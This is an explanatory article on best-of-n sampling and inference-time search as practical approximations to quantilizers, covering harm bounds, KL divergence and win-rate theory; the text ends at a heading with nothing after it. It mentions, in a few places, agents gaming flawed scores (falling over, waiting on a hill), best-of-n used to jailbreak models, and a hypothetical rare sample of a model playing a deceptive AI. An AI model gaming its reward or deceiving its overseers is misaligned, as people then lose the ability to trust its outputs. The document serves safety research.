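# Best-of-n sampling and inference-time search as practical quantilizers

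## Quantilizers, reward models and best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling gets better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a scoring program rates each one, and the user receives the highest-rated answer. A quantilizer is a theoretical design for an AI system that picks at random from the best few per cent of the actions a trusted source would produce, instead of taking the single best action it can find. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI, proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a way to limit the damage that a badly specified goal can do. Engineers adopted best-of-n because it is simple and it works, but the two selection rules are closely related, so Taylor's theorems are relevant to a method in practical use.

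### Scoring a summary

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They wanted summaries that convey the post faithfully to someone who reads only the summary. No formula computes how well a summary does this, and having people judge it takes time and money. Researchers had long relied on ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference, although several studies had found that ROUGE scores match human judgement poorly.

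A poor match does little harm when the metric only grades summaries that weren't written to score well on it. It matters much more when a system searches for the summary with the highest score, because a text can share many phrases with the reference and still garble the post. This is Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," an idea from economics that OpenAI quoted at the start of a 2022 blog post on best-of-n sampling.

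The *base policy* is the model that generates the candidates, or more exactly its probability distribution over answers before any selection. The *true reward* is the quality we want, here the faithfulness of the summary. The *proxy reward* is the score used to select among the candidates. It usually comes from a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

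To train a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues showed people a post and two summaries and asked which summary was better. Their dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. The network began as a copy of a model that could already write summaries, with a new final layer that outputs one number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of summary $y$ of post $x$. For each comparison, training pushes down the quantity

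$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the preferred summary scores well above the rejected one. A gap between two scores therefore has a definite meaning: it is the log odds that a labeler would choose the first summary over the second. A gap of 0 is a coin flip, a gap of 1 corresponds to about 73%, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Only gaps matter in training, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues placed it at the average score of the human-written reference summaries.

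Some errors enter through the labels, before the reward model is trained. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so careful people would disagree about many of the labels. Length also affects the judgements. The trained models wrote longer summaries than the references, and when the researchers controlled for length, people's preference for the models' summaries fell by about 5%. The reward model must then generalize from about 65,000 pairs to any text a search might find, including text unlike anything the labelers saw.

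### Taylor's quantilizer

Theorists often model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer, which takes whichever available action it expects to have the most value. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor proposed an alternative, the quantilizer, in forum posts in September 2015 and January 2016 and in a paper for a 2016 workshop, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization".

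A *q-quantilizer* is defined by a base policy, a score and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks all possible answers from highest to lowest score and keeps the top ones until their total probability under the base policy reaches q. Then it samples one of them in proportion to their base probabilities. If $D(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ under the base policy, the quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ is $D(a)/q$ for answers above the cut-off and zero for answers below it. An answer that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability.

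Suppose the highest-scoring summary has a base probability of 4%, the next one 16%, and the rest share the remaining 80%. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 10% of this probability. It returns the top summary with probability 0.04/0.1, or 40%. The other 6% comes from the second summary, which it returns with probability 0.06/0.1, or 60%. With q = 1, a quantilizer samples from the base policy. As q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer approaches a maximizer that chooses among the answers the base policy could produce.

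A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top-scoring 10% of the base policy's probability mass, not the top 10% of distinct answers, and the safety argument depends on this. If the base policy would write a bizarre, high-scoring summary once in a million tries, the quantilizer writes it at most once in 100,000, however inflated its score.

Taylor's guarantee follows in one line. Let $c(a)$ be the harm that answer $a$ does and that the score misses, and suppose harm is never negative. Since $Q(a)$ never exceeds $D(a)/q$,

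$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base policy, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. If the base policy invents a damaging claim about a named person in one summary out of 1,000, the 0.1-quantilizer does so in at most one out of 100. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance what the harm is or how the reward model errs.

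A bound on harm is useful only if selection also improves performance. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restated Taylor's result to include both effects. If k is the expected hidden harm of the base policy, the quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. Shrinking q raises both the expected score and the deduction. For example, if scores under the base policy are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and k is 0.02, plain sampling guarantees 0.48. A 0.2-quantilizer guarantees 0.80, the highest guarantee at any q. At q = 0.02 the average score is 0.99, but the deduction is 1, so the guarantee is just below zero. These are worst-case figures, and a real system might do much better, but they show why harder selection is not always better.

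Taylor also proved that no selection rule can achieve a higher expected score than the q-quantilizer if it must keep expected harm within 1/q times that of the base policy for every non-negative harm function.

The proof starts from the possibility that all the harm comes from one answer. To meet the condition even then, a rule cannot make any answer more than 1/q times as likely as it originally was. A rule gets the highest expected score within that limit by raising the probability of the top-scoring answers to the limit and giving the rest zero, which is the definition of a quantilizer. A maximizer breaks the limit because it puts all its probability on one answer, however rare that answer was. Carey points out that a system has the same problem if it adds a bonus for resembling human behaviour to the score and then picks the answer with the highest total. It still puts all its probability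 on one answer, so its losses can be unlimited.

### Where the guarantee gives out

A quantilizer's safety depends mostly on its base policy, because the theorem limits only how much selection can multiply the harm that policy would cause. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, which makes the system more likely to choose conventional strategies. This helps only to the extent that the system imitates people accurately and those people are worth imitating.

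A second weakness is that repeated use can loosen the quantilizer's limit. Suppose a system applies a 0.125-quantilizer to two decisions in a row. Each application can make a given choice 8 times as likely, so a particular pair of choices can become 64 times as likely. Applying the quantilizer once to the pair would keep the limit at 8. Taylor noted that the factor of 8 still holds under repeated use if the harms of the separate decisions add up. The factor of 64 matters when the harm comes from the combination, as when two steps are dangerous only if taken together.

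The guarantee also assumes that harm is never negative. Taylor worried about settings where ordinary actions have very large effects in both directions. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have an unscored effect worth +1,000 and the other half an effect worth −1,000. These cancel on average, so the base policy looks harmless, but the top tenth by score might consist entirely of the −1,000 kind. Carey proved more generally that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, a quantilizer with q below 1 has no guarantee, and only plain imitation does. Summary writing is probably closer to the favourable case, since a hidden flaw can ruin a high-scoring summary while a hidden virtue can improve it only so much.

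Carey also ran one of the few direct tests, using three simulated control tasks in which an agent could score well by cheating. In a car-driving task, the score rewarded moving to the right, so an agent could earn it by waiting on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish line. In a hopping-robot task, the score rewarded leaning forward, which an agent could do by falling over. In a pinball game, Carey left the score unchanged but counted trapping the ball between two bumpers as cheating. The base policy was recorded human play, with 380 to 3,835 runs per task, and the quantilizers were networks that imitated only the top-scoring fraction of those runs.

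In all three tasks, an agent that maximized the flawed score did well on that score but badly on the true objective, where the quantilizers beat it. Compared with plain imitation of all the human runs, only the hopping robot at q = 0.01 showed a substantial gain, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task in which the theorem applied. The experiments were small, and a network that imitates a few dozen selected runs only approximates a true quantilizer. Still, the results are stronger evidence that quantilizing avoids the worst failures of maximizing than that it improves much on the base policy.

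### Best-of-n sampling

Language models made a much easier implementation possible, since anyone with access to a model can draw as many samples from it as they will pay for. Best-of-n sampling, which engineers also call rejection sampling or reranking, works as follows:

1. Fix a prompt and a number n.
2. Draw n independent answers from the base policy.
3. Score each answer with the reward model.
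4. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

In best-of-n sampling, n corresponds roughly to 1/q in a quantilizer. The method needs no further training of the language model, but it takes more computation each time the model is used. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, call it "popular and effective" but note that it cuts the rate at which a system can produce answers by a factor of n.

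Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling in a side experiment in 2020. Their main method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters so that it produces higher-scoring summaries. Best-of-n let them optimize a score without that training, so they could compare how people judged summaries selected by the reward model and summaries selected by ROUGE. People judged the ones selected by the reward model to be better.

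Best-of-n sampling produced a headline result in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, following links and quoting passages as references. The researchers trained the base policy on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser as the model, and the reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. They then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers per question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

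With 64 samples, human judges preferred the selected answer to an unselected one from the same model 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the figure was 58%. Judges also preferred the selected answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and Nakano and colleagues note that imitation alone would not be expected to exceed 50%. The selected answers beat the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, but Nakano and colleagues put less weight on this result, partly because differences in style could reveal which answer came from the machine. Since people made all these judgments, selection at n = 64 had raised something close to the true reward as well as the reward model's score.

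Best-of-n's advantage over reinforcement learning may have come partly from making more attempts. With 64 samples, the model ran 64 browsing sessions per question, and the reward model could select among them once their results were available. OpenAI made the same point in its 2022 post and added that even four samples gave a significant boost.

None of this work set out to build a quantilizer, and LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But in a forum discussion, one commenter explained how an engineer would build one today. The engineer starts with a policy they believe is safe, such as a language model or a system that imitates people. They draw many samples, score them with a reward model, and estimate the score that marks off the top few per cent. Then they keep sampling until an answer beats that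 score, and return it. Apart from errors in the estimate, this is exactly Taylor's rule. The commenter also gave a simpler alternative, drawing N samples and taking the best one, which they called "almost as good".

The recipe's first step is the hard part. Another participant remarked that language models have learned from a lot of fiction, which skews their picture of what people would do. If the model gives harmful answers 5% of the time without selection, a 0.1-quantilizer built on it can give them 50% of the time without violating Taylor's bound.

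## In what sense best-of-n is a quantilizer

The forum commenter called drawing N samples and taking the best "almost as good" as quantilizing, but did not say how close the two rules are. We can calculate this from each answer's *rank* u, the share of the base policy's probability that lies on lower-scoring answers. An answer at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the model would write for the same prompt. Ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, but this doesn't matter here because both rules depend only on the order of the scores.

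### The probability ratio

Assume for now that no single answer has more than a tiny probability and that no two answers tie. A draw from the base policy is then equally likely to land at any rank from 0 to 1. Best-of-n returns an answer ranked u or lower only when all n draws land at u or lower, and for independent draws this has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the selected answer's rank. Since the base policy's density is 1 at every rank, the result is also the *probability ratio*, the number of times more likely an answer is after selection than before it:

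$$w_{\text{best-of-}n}(u)=n\,u^{\,n-1}.$$

A quantilizer's ratio is flat:

$$w_q(u)=\begin{cases}1/q & \text{if } u\ge 1-q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With n = 10, best-of-n makes answers at the very top 10 times as likely as before, those at the 95th percentile 6.3 times and those at the 90th 3.9 times. Answers below about the 77th percentile become less likely, and a median answer is only about a fiftieth as likely as before. A 0.1-quantilizer multiplies the probability of every answer in the top tenth by 10 and never returns anything else. Best-of-10 returns an answer from outside the top tenth 35% of the time, which is the chance that all ten draws miss it ($0.9^{10}$).

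Since u never exceeds 1, the ratio never exceeds n. Taylor's harm bound requires only an upper limit on this ratio, so the expected harm of best-of-n is at most n times that of its base policy. This is the same worst-case bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The two methods differ in that best-of-n's weight increases gradually with u, while the quantilizer's changes abruptly at a cut-off.

The same bound can be proved without using ranks. Best-of-n returns one of the n answers it drew. If harm is never negative, that answer's harm can't exceed the total harm of the batch, which is on average n times the base policy's expected harm. The proof doesn't depend on the reward model, so the bound would hold even if an adversary had written that model.

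Language models sometimes give one answer a large probability, especially when the answer is a single word or number. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact distribution for this case, still assuming no ties. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a draw scores no higher than answer y, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower, so that the gap between them is y's own base probability. Best-of-n returns y with probability

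$$F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

In the previous section's example, the top two summaries have base probabilities of 4% and 16%. Best-of-10 returns the first 34% of the time and the second 56% of the time, while the 0.1-quantilizer returns them 40% and 60% of the time.

*BOND* (2024) proposes training a model to imitate best-of-n so that it needs only one sample per query. The paper splits the exact probability ratio into two factors. One is $F(y)^{n-1}$, which is at most 1. The other lies between 1 and n, and equals n when no single answer has appreciable probability. The ratio therefore never exceeds n, and it reduces to $n\,u^{n-1}$ when repeated answers are too rare to matter.

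### What the slope costs

Because of its slope, best-of-n gets less proxy reward on average than a quantilizer with the same harm bound. Its answer has an average rank of n/(n+1). By symmetry, one extra draw from the base policy would have a 1/(n+1) chance of being the best of all n+1, so the selected answer beats it with probability n/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues call this the win rate, and they prove that n/(n+1) is an upper limit when single answers can have substantial probability. The quantilizer with the same harm bound has q = 1/n and an average rank of 1 − 1/(2n). For n = 10 the two averages are 0.909 and 0.95, so best-of-10 falls nearly twice as far short of the top.

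Taylor's optimality theorem implies a gap of this kind, because best-of-n reaches its ceiling only at u = 1 and puts much of its probability on lower-ranked answers.

The slope also weakens the guarantee on true performance. In the previous section's toy case, with an expected hidden harm of 0.02, best-of-n guarantees at least n/(n+1) − 0.02n. This bound peaks at 0.737 when n = 6, compared with 0.48 for plain sampling and 0.80 for the best quantilizer. Best-of-n, the simpler rule, therefore achieves about four-fifths of the best quantilizer's improvement over plain sampling.

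### Picking at random among the top k

To get closer to a quantilizer, an engineer can draw N answers, rank them, and pick one at random from the top k. Two commenters on *Explained simply: Quantilizers* suggested versions of this. One of them recalled that the approximation has good guarantees but couldn't remember how good.

They are easy to work out. An answer of rank u makes the top k if at most k − 1 of the other N − 1 draws beat it, and each of those draws beats it with probability 1 − u. There are N draws in the batch, and each answer in the top k has a 1/k chance of being the one returned, so the probability ratio is

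$$w_{k,N}(u)=\frac{N}{k}\,\Pr\big[\text{at most }k-1\text{ of the other }N-1\text{ draws beat }u\big].$$

A probability is at most 1, so the ratio is at most N/k. This bound holds exactly at every finite N. Setting k = 1 gives best-of-N. If N grows while k/N stays fixed at q, the share of the batch that scores higher than a given answer converges to 1 − u. The probability in the formula then tends to 1 above the quantilizer's cut-off and to 0 below it, so the rule becomes an ideal quantilizer in the limit.

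The average rank also has a simple form. The j-th best of N draws has an average rank of 1 − j/(N+1), and averaging over the top k gives

$$1-\frac{k+1}{2(N+1)}.$$

| Rule | Highest probability ratio | Share of answers from below the top tenth | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10 | 34.9% | 0.909 |
| Random pick from top 10 of 100 | 10 | 11.9% | 0.946 |
| Random pick from top 100 of 1,000 | 10 | 3.8% | 0.950 |
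| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 0% | 0.950 |
| Best of 19 | 19 | 13.5% | 0.950 |

Going from 10 draws to 100 raises the average rank by 0.036, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.004. The threshold recipe from the previous section takes less compute, because once the engineer knows the cutoff score for the top tenth, beating it takes ten draws on average. But that score differs from prompt to prompt, and estimating it also takes draws.

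A simpler way to match the quantilizer's average rank of 0.95 is to raise n to 19, as in the last row. Whether best-of-19 is milder than the quantilizer depends on the measure. Its highest probability ratio is 19, compared with the quantilizer's 10, but its KL divergence is lower, at 2.00 nats compared with 2.30 (the next section derives these figures). KL divergence is the average logarithm of the probability ratio over the answers a rule returns, so best-of-19 departs less from the base policy on average. Its ratio exceeds 10 only for the top 3.5% of the base policy's probability.

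Whether the 0.1-quantilizer or best-of-19 is safer depends on where the harmful answers rank. If they fill the top 1% of ranks, the base policy returns one 1% of the time, the quantilizer 10% of the time and best-of-19 17% of the time. If they instead fill the band from the 90th to the 95th percentile, which is 5% of the base policy's output, the quantilizer returns one 50% of the time and best-of-19 only 24% of the time. An operator who suspects that the reward model's worst errors are at the very top has a reason to prefer the quantilizer. So does an operator who knows nothing about where the errors are and wants to limit the worst-case risk.

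If errors do collect at the top, one response is to skip it. A commenter on *Explained simply: Quantilizers* proposed sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the 90th to the 100th. This band also holds a tenth of the probability, so the ceiling is still 10 and the worst-case bound is no better. The average rank drops to 0.90, slightly below that of best-of-10. The change helps only if the lower band contains fewer errors, and another participant doubted that it usually does.

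### A one-in-a-million answer

Suppose that the base policy writes a certain harmful answer once in a million draws, and that the reward model, by mistake, scores it above everything else. A maximizer that searched all possible answers would return it every time. Best-of-n returns it exactly when it turns up in the batch, which has probability

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n.$$

Suppose the top-scoring output has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn in a single sample. At n = 100, best-of-n returns it about 1 time in 10,000, almost exactly as often as the bound allows. The chance rises to 1% at n = 10,000, 9.5% at n = 100,000, and about 63% at n = one million. A quantilizer with q set to one in a million would return it every time, so best-of-n is somewhat safer at that extreme.

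*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) states the general principle that best-of-n cannot create an exploit the base policy would never write, because every answer it returns came from that policy. Its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability under that policy and on the number of draws. An attacker who wants a rare answer can therefore keep sampling until it appears. Beirami and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that use best-of-n as an effective way to jailbreak models, which means getting them to produce what their safety training suppresses.

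The 1 in 10,000 figure is for one query, and a deployed system answers many. If a service uses best-of-100 on a million prompts, and each prompt has a harmful answer of this kind, the operator should expect about 100 harmful answers, compared with one without selection. The risk here depends on the total number of draws. An operator who makes a million draws for a single query has a 63% chance of returning the harmful answer, and spreading those draws over 10,000 queries at n = 100 gives the same chance of returning at least one.

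When harms are small and simply add up, a factor-of-n increase may be acceptable. A harm that must not happen even once requires a much safer base policy. Keeping the probability of such a harm below 1% over a million queries at n = 100 would require the base policy's rate to be about one in 10 billion. Testing could hardly establish a rate that low, because a run of m harmless samples shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/m. The operator would need some 30 billion samples without a failure. Taylor's bound limits the risk in the selected answers based on what is known about the base policy, but for very rare harms that knowledge is difficult to get.

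### A few bits of choice

One critic argued that quantilizers are nothing new, because a q-quantilizer is, for practical purposes, a perfect optimizer that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits. In best-of-64, for example, the base policy writes 64 answers and the reward model only picks one of them, a choice that takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits to specify.

The critic's proof compares the two designs in both directions, up to a constant number of bits. An optimizer limited to strategies with descriptions of b bits or fewer has fewer than $2^{b+1}$ to choose from. If short descriptions get a proportionate share of the base policy's probability, the best strategy has a share of roughly $2^{-b}$, and a quantilizer with q of about that size will find it or do equally well. In the other direction, a random-number generator with a fixed seed can produce a long list of draws from the base policy. A draw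 from the top $2^{-b}$ should appear within the first few multiples of $2^b$ entries, so the optimizer can specify it by its position in the list, using about b bits. The critic added that MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its outputs and had found this unsatisfactory, and the critic concluded that quantilizers were a failure.

The equivalence is at least roughly right, but that conclusion depends on the base policy. Others answered with the example of a humanoid robot that has to make coffee. If the base policy is random motor commands, almost every draw leaves the robot twitching on the floor. A quantilizer would need an astronomically small q to get any coffee, which makes 1/q so large that the harm bound is worthless. If the base policy instead imitates people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer can do better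 than those people while making any hidden harm at most four times as likely. This quantilizer is also an optimizer with two bits of output, but those bits select among things that people would do.

A short output can still have large effects, for example if it starts a second, unrestricted optimizer. When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it argued that building a maximizer may be an excellent way to reach a target score, but that a quantilizer will avoid doing so if the base policy would very rarely hand the task to one.

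Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, accepted that everything about a quantilizer is relative to the base policy, but was still sceptical. He compared a language model that writes plans as a good and capable person would with a quantilizer that samples the model many times and returns the top output. In his view, the quantilizer is more dangerous than the plain model to the extent that it is more powerful. As the number of samples grows, the top output is more likely to be text the model would rarely write. One of those rare samples might come from the model playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be a good human biologist. The gain also takes a lot of compute, since each extra bit of selection doubles the number of samples. Jermyn thought a bigger model trained for longer would probably do better.

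A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other ways of optimizing, not safer than the underlying generative model. That is the right comparison for a task the base policy already manages fairly often. If it succeeds one time in ten and the scorer can recognize success, best-of-22 succeeds 90% of the time and multiplies hidden harm by at most 22. But if the base policy almost never manages the task, such as finding a cure for cancer, the operator must ask for something very improbable, and no selection rule can deliver that while staying close to what is probable.

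### What the guarantee assumes

The factor of n applies only to a single selection, because the ratios can multiply when a system selects at every step of a longer task. The factor also depends on assumptions about harm, the base policy and the draws.

Taylor's bound assumes that harm is never negative, so no answer has a hidden benefit. Carey worked out what happens if hidden benefits are possible but never larger than some cap c. His proof uses only the ceiling on the probability ratio, so it covers best-of-n as well. If k is again the base policy's expected hidden harm, counted net of benefits, the guaranteed true performance is the expected proxy reward minus

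$$nk+(n-1)c.$$

The extra term is needed because hidden benefits in ordinary answers can offset large harms in others, so that the average is still k. With n = 10, k = 0.02 and c = 0.01, the deduction grows from 0.20 to 0.29.

Carey also considered the reverse case, where hidden harm has a cap but hidden benefits don't. In that case, either plain sampling or taking the highest-scoring answer gives a better guarantee than limiting selection, and which of the two is better depends on the numbers. Someone who uses best-of-n on practice maths problems, where the worst result is a wrong answer, may have little reason to keep n small for safety.

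The base policy must be trustworthy as it is actually run. Changing the prompt or raising the sampling temperature (which makes the model's choices more random) changes the distribution, and a harm rate measured under the old settings may no longer apply. In a forum post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey described the assumption in terms of a teacher, who may leave some failures out of the score but not the mistakes they often make themselves. Everything important has to be in either the score or the demonstrations. He added that a small multiple of human performance has to be enough for the task, and that the score has to rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. He thought it an open question whether any realistic and important task meets all these conditions.

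Finally, the draws must come straight from the base policy. The exact ratio $n\,u^{n-1}$ requires them to be independent. The ceiling of n requires only that each draw, taken on its own, follow the base distribution, because the batch's expected total harm is then n times the base policy's even if the draws are correlated. A search that scores its candidates and then rewrites the best one violates even this weaker condition, because its later candidates come from a different distribution with no known bound on its harm rate.

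A commenter on *Explained simply: Quantilizers* raised a similar problem, asking whether a superintelligence could fill the list of candidates with thousands of minor variations on one effective, dangerous action. The reply was that a separate model, which imitates trusted people, writes the list, and the superintelligence only picks from it. Best-of-n separates these roles only if the model that writes the candidates isn't adapting them to the score used to choose among them.

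## What best-of-n costs in KL divergence

The factor of n is a worst case that only the top answers reach. Papers on language models usually report the KL divergence instead, which averages the log of the ratio. A rule that made every answer it returned e (about 2.72) times as likely would have a KL divergence of 1 nat. Engineers use KL divergence to measure drift from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues argue that when it is small, the selected policy largely keeps the base policy's abilities, including those that the reward model doesn't score.

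### Deriving the formula

Every answer a quantilizer returns is 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the quantilizer's KL divergence from that distribution is log(1/q), or 2.30 nats for q = 0.1.

For best-of-n, the ratio at rank u is $n\,u^{n-1}$, which is also the density of the selected answer's rank. The average of the log ratio is therefore

$$\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\log\big(n\,u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\log u\,du.$$

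Integration by parts shows that the last integral equals −1/n, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The first term is the log of best-of-n's highest ratio, which is also the KL divergence of a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The second term is how much lower best-of-n's KL divergence is because its ratio rises gradually, and it approaches 1 nat as n grows. For n = 19, the formula gives 2.944 − 0.947 = 1.997, which rounds to the 2.00 nats quoted in the previous section.

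| n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | KL of a quantilizer with q = 1/n (nats) | Win-rate ceiling, n/(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.77 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.61 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 11.00 | 99.998% |

Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 nats of KL divergence. In its 2022 post, OpenAI called this slow growth the main limitation of best-of-n, which it considered suitable only for small amounts of optimization. In OpenAI's summarization work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

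### An upper bound, not an equality

The derivation treats rank as continuous, which requires that no single answer have appreciable probability. OpenAI's post stated this condition, but a language model's text is discrete, so each answer it gives has positive probability. Beirami and colleagues proved that for such a model the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. They list six earlier works that gave the formula as an equality.

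Their counterexample has two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with a base probability of one half. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The exact KL divergence is

$$\log 2-h(2^{-n}),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Since h is never negative, the exact KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. At n = 4 the exact value is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 10 the exact value is 0.69 and the formula gives 1.40. At n = 1,000 the exact value is still 0.69, but the formula gives 5.91. Once the batch is almost certain to contain the good answer, more draws barely change the exact value, while the formula's value keeps growing.

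The excess comes from choices between identical texts. The good answer occupies every rank from 0.5 to 1. If a batch contains it twice, at ranks 0.6 and 0.9, picking the higher copy doesn't change the output, yet the integral includes that choice as drift. The answer's true ratio is the average of $n\,u^{n-1}$ over the ranks it occupies. Because x log x is convex, averaging the ratio before taking logs gives a smaller total. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derived the same bound from the data-processing inequality, the rule that making data coarser can't increase a KL divergence. The proof also allows ties in the score if selection leaves the relative frequencies of tied answers unchanged.

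The formula is accurate when a batch rarely contains the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues showed that it overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\sum_y p(y)^2$, where p(y) is the base probability of answer y. This bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs in a batch. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the formula is off by at most 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. The bound is loose. With 100 equally likely answers and n = 10, it is 1.8 nats, while the actual error is below 0.001. For equally likely answers, the formula is badly wrong only once n exceeds the number of possible answers.

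The formula can fail at a much smaller n when the distribution is uneven. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, the best of five answers has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best answer, and the true KL divergence is 1.4 nats, compared with 3.6 from the formula. The true divergence rises again only when n is large enough to find the best answer, near 10,000.

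They also tested four prompts on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. For prompts whose answers vary little, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above the true value even at n of about 20. They hand-picked the prompts and scored answers by the model's own log-probability, which favours common answers and so makes repeats more likely. But they saw similar trends when they scored answers by brevity instead.

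For cases like these they proposed an estimator that needs only ε, the base probability of the answer that best-of-n returned:

$$d_n(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big[\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big]+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

The second term is the exact contribution of a top-ranked answer with probability ε. The first term treats everything ranked below that answer as continuous. In the two-answer example at n = 10, the estimator gives 0.687 nats, and the true value is 0.685. Beirami and colleagues proved that the estimator is an upper bound if ε is the probability of the best possible answer. An operator sees only the returned answer. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the bound holds on average when ε is the probability of that answer. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical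 trials. A single estimate can be far off when some returned answers are common and others are rare, so an operator should average over many batches.

The formula errs in the safe direction. A published curve that plots reward against the formula overstates how far best-of-n drifted, so the real trade-off is at least as good as the curve shows.

### How good the trade is

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which policy has the highest win rate against the base policy at a given KL divergence. They assumed that individual answers are improbable enough for the continuous formulas to hold. The win rate then equals the average rank, so the best policy raises the average rank as far as the KL limit allows. It does this by multiplying the base probability of an answer of rank u by a factor proportional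 to $e^{cu}$, where the constant c depends on the KL limit.

Best-of-n uses the power $u^{n-1}$ instead of an exponential, but the win rates are almost identical. The largest gap is at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the best policy with the same KL divergence wins 67.6%. By n = 10 the gap is about 0.04 percentage points. Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is "essentially optimal".

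Best-of-n wins more often than a quantilizer with the same KL divergence, whereas the previous section's comparison, which gave both rules the same highest ratio, favoured the quantilizer. The quantilizer that matches best-of-10's KL divergence has q = 0.246 and wins 87.7% of the time, compared with 90.9% for best-of-10. The two theorems favour different rules because Taylor's limits the largest ratio, while Gui and colleagues' limits the average log ratio. Beirami and colleagues also found that best-of-n has a higher win rate for a given KL divergence than sampling until an answer passes a threshold, which is how an engineer would build a quantilizer. However, the threshold method raises the reward more for a given amount of computation.

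A win rate counts a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one. On average score, best-of-n can do noticeably worse than the best policy with the same KL divergence. In an example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), it stays well short of the best trade-off between average score and KL divergence until n is about 50.

A larger limitation is that the theorem uses the same reward to select answers and to decide which answer wins. In practice a proxy reward selects the answer, so the theorem applies to wins on the proxy reward. For WebGPT at n = 64, the win-rate ceiling is 98.5%, and answers written after a browsing session vary enough that selection should come close to it on the reward model's scores. But human judges preferred the selected answer only 68% of the time. Part of that gap is noise in human judgement, which would keep even a perfect selector below 98.5%, but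 the optimality result does not explain the rest.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, distinguish the proxy win rate from the true win rate. They measure a reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two ordinary answers is better. Because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, its true win rate can fall below its proxy win rate by at most n times this error. With a 1% error, best-of-16 has a proxy win rate of about 94% and a true win rate of at least 78%. With a 10% error, the lower bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Researchers agreed on only 73% of comparisons between the summaries discussed in the first section, so a reward model trained on such labels probably errs on far more than 1% of pairs. The guarantee relies on the limit on how much more likely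 any answer can become, and a limit on KL divergence alone would not provide it.

### An average can hide a rare answer

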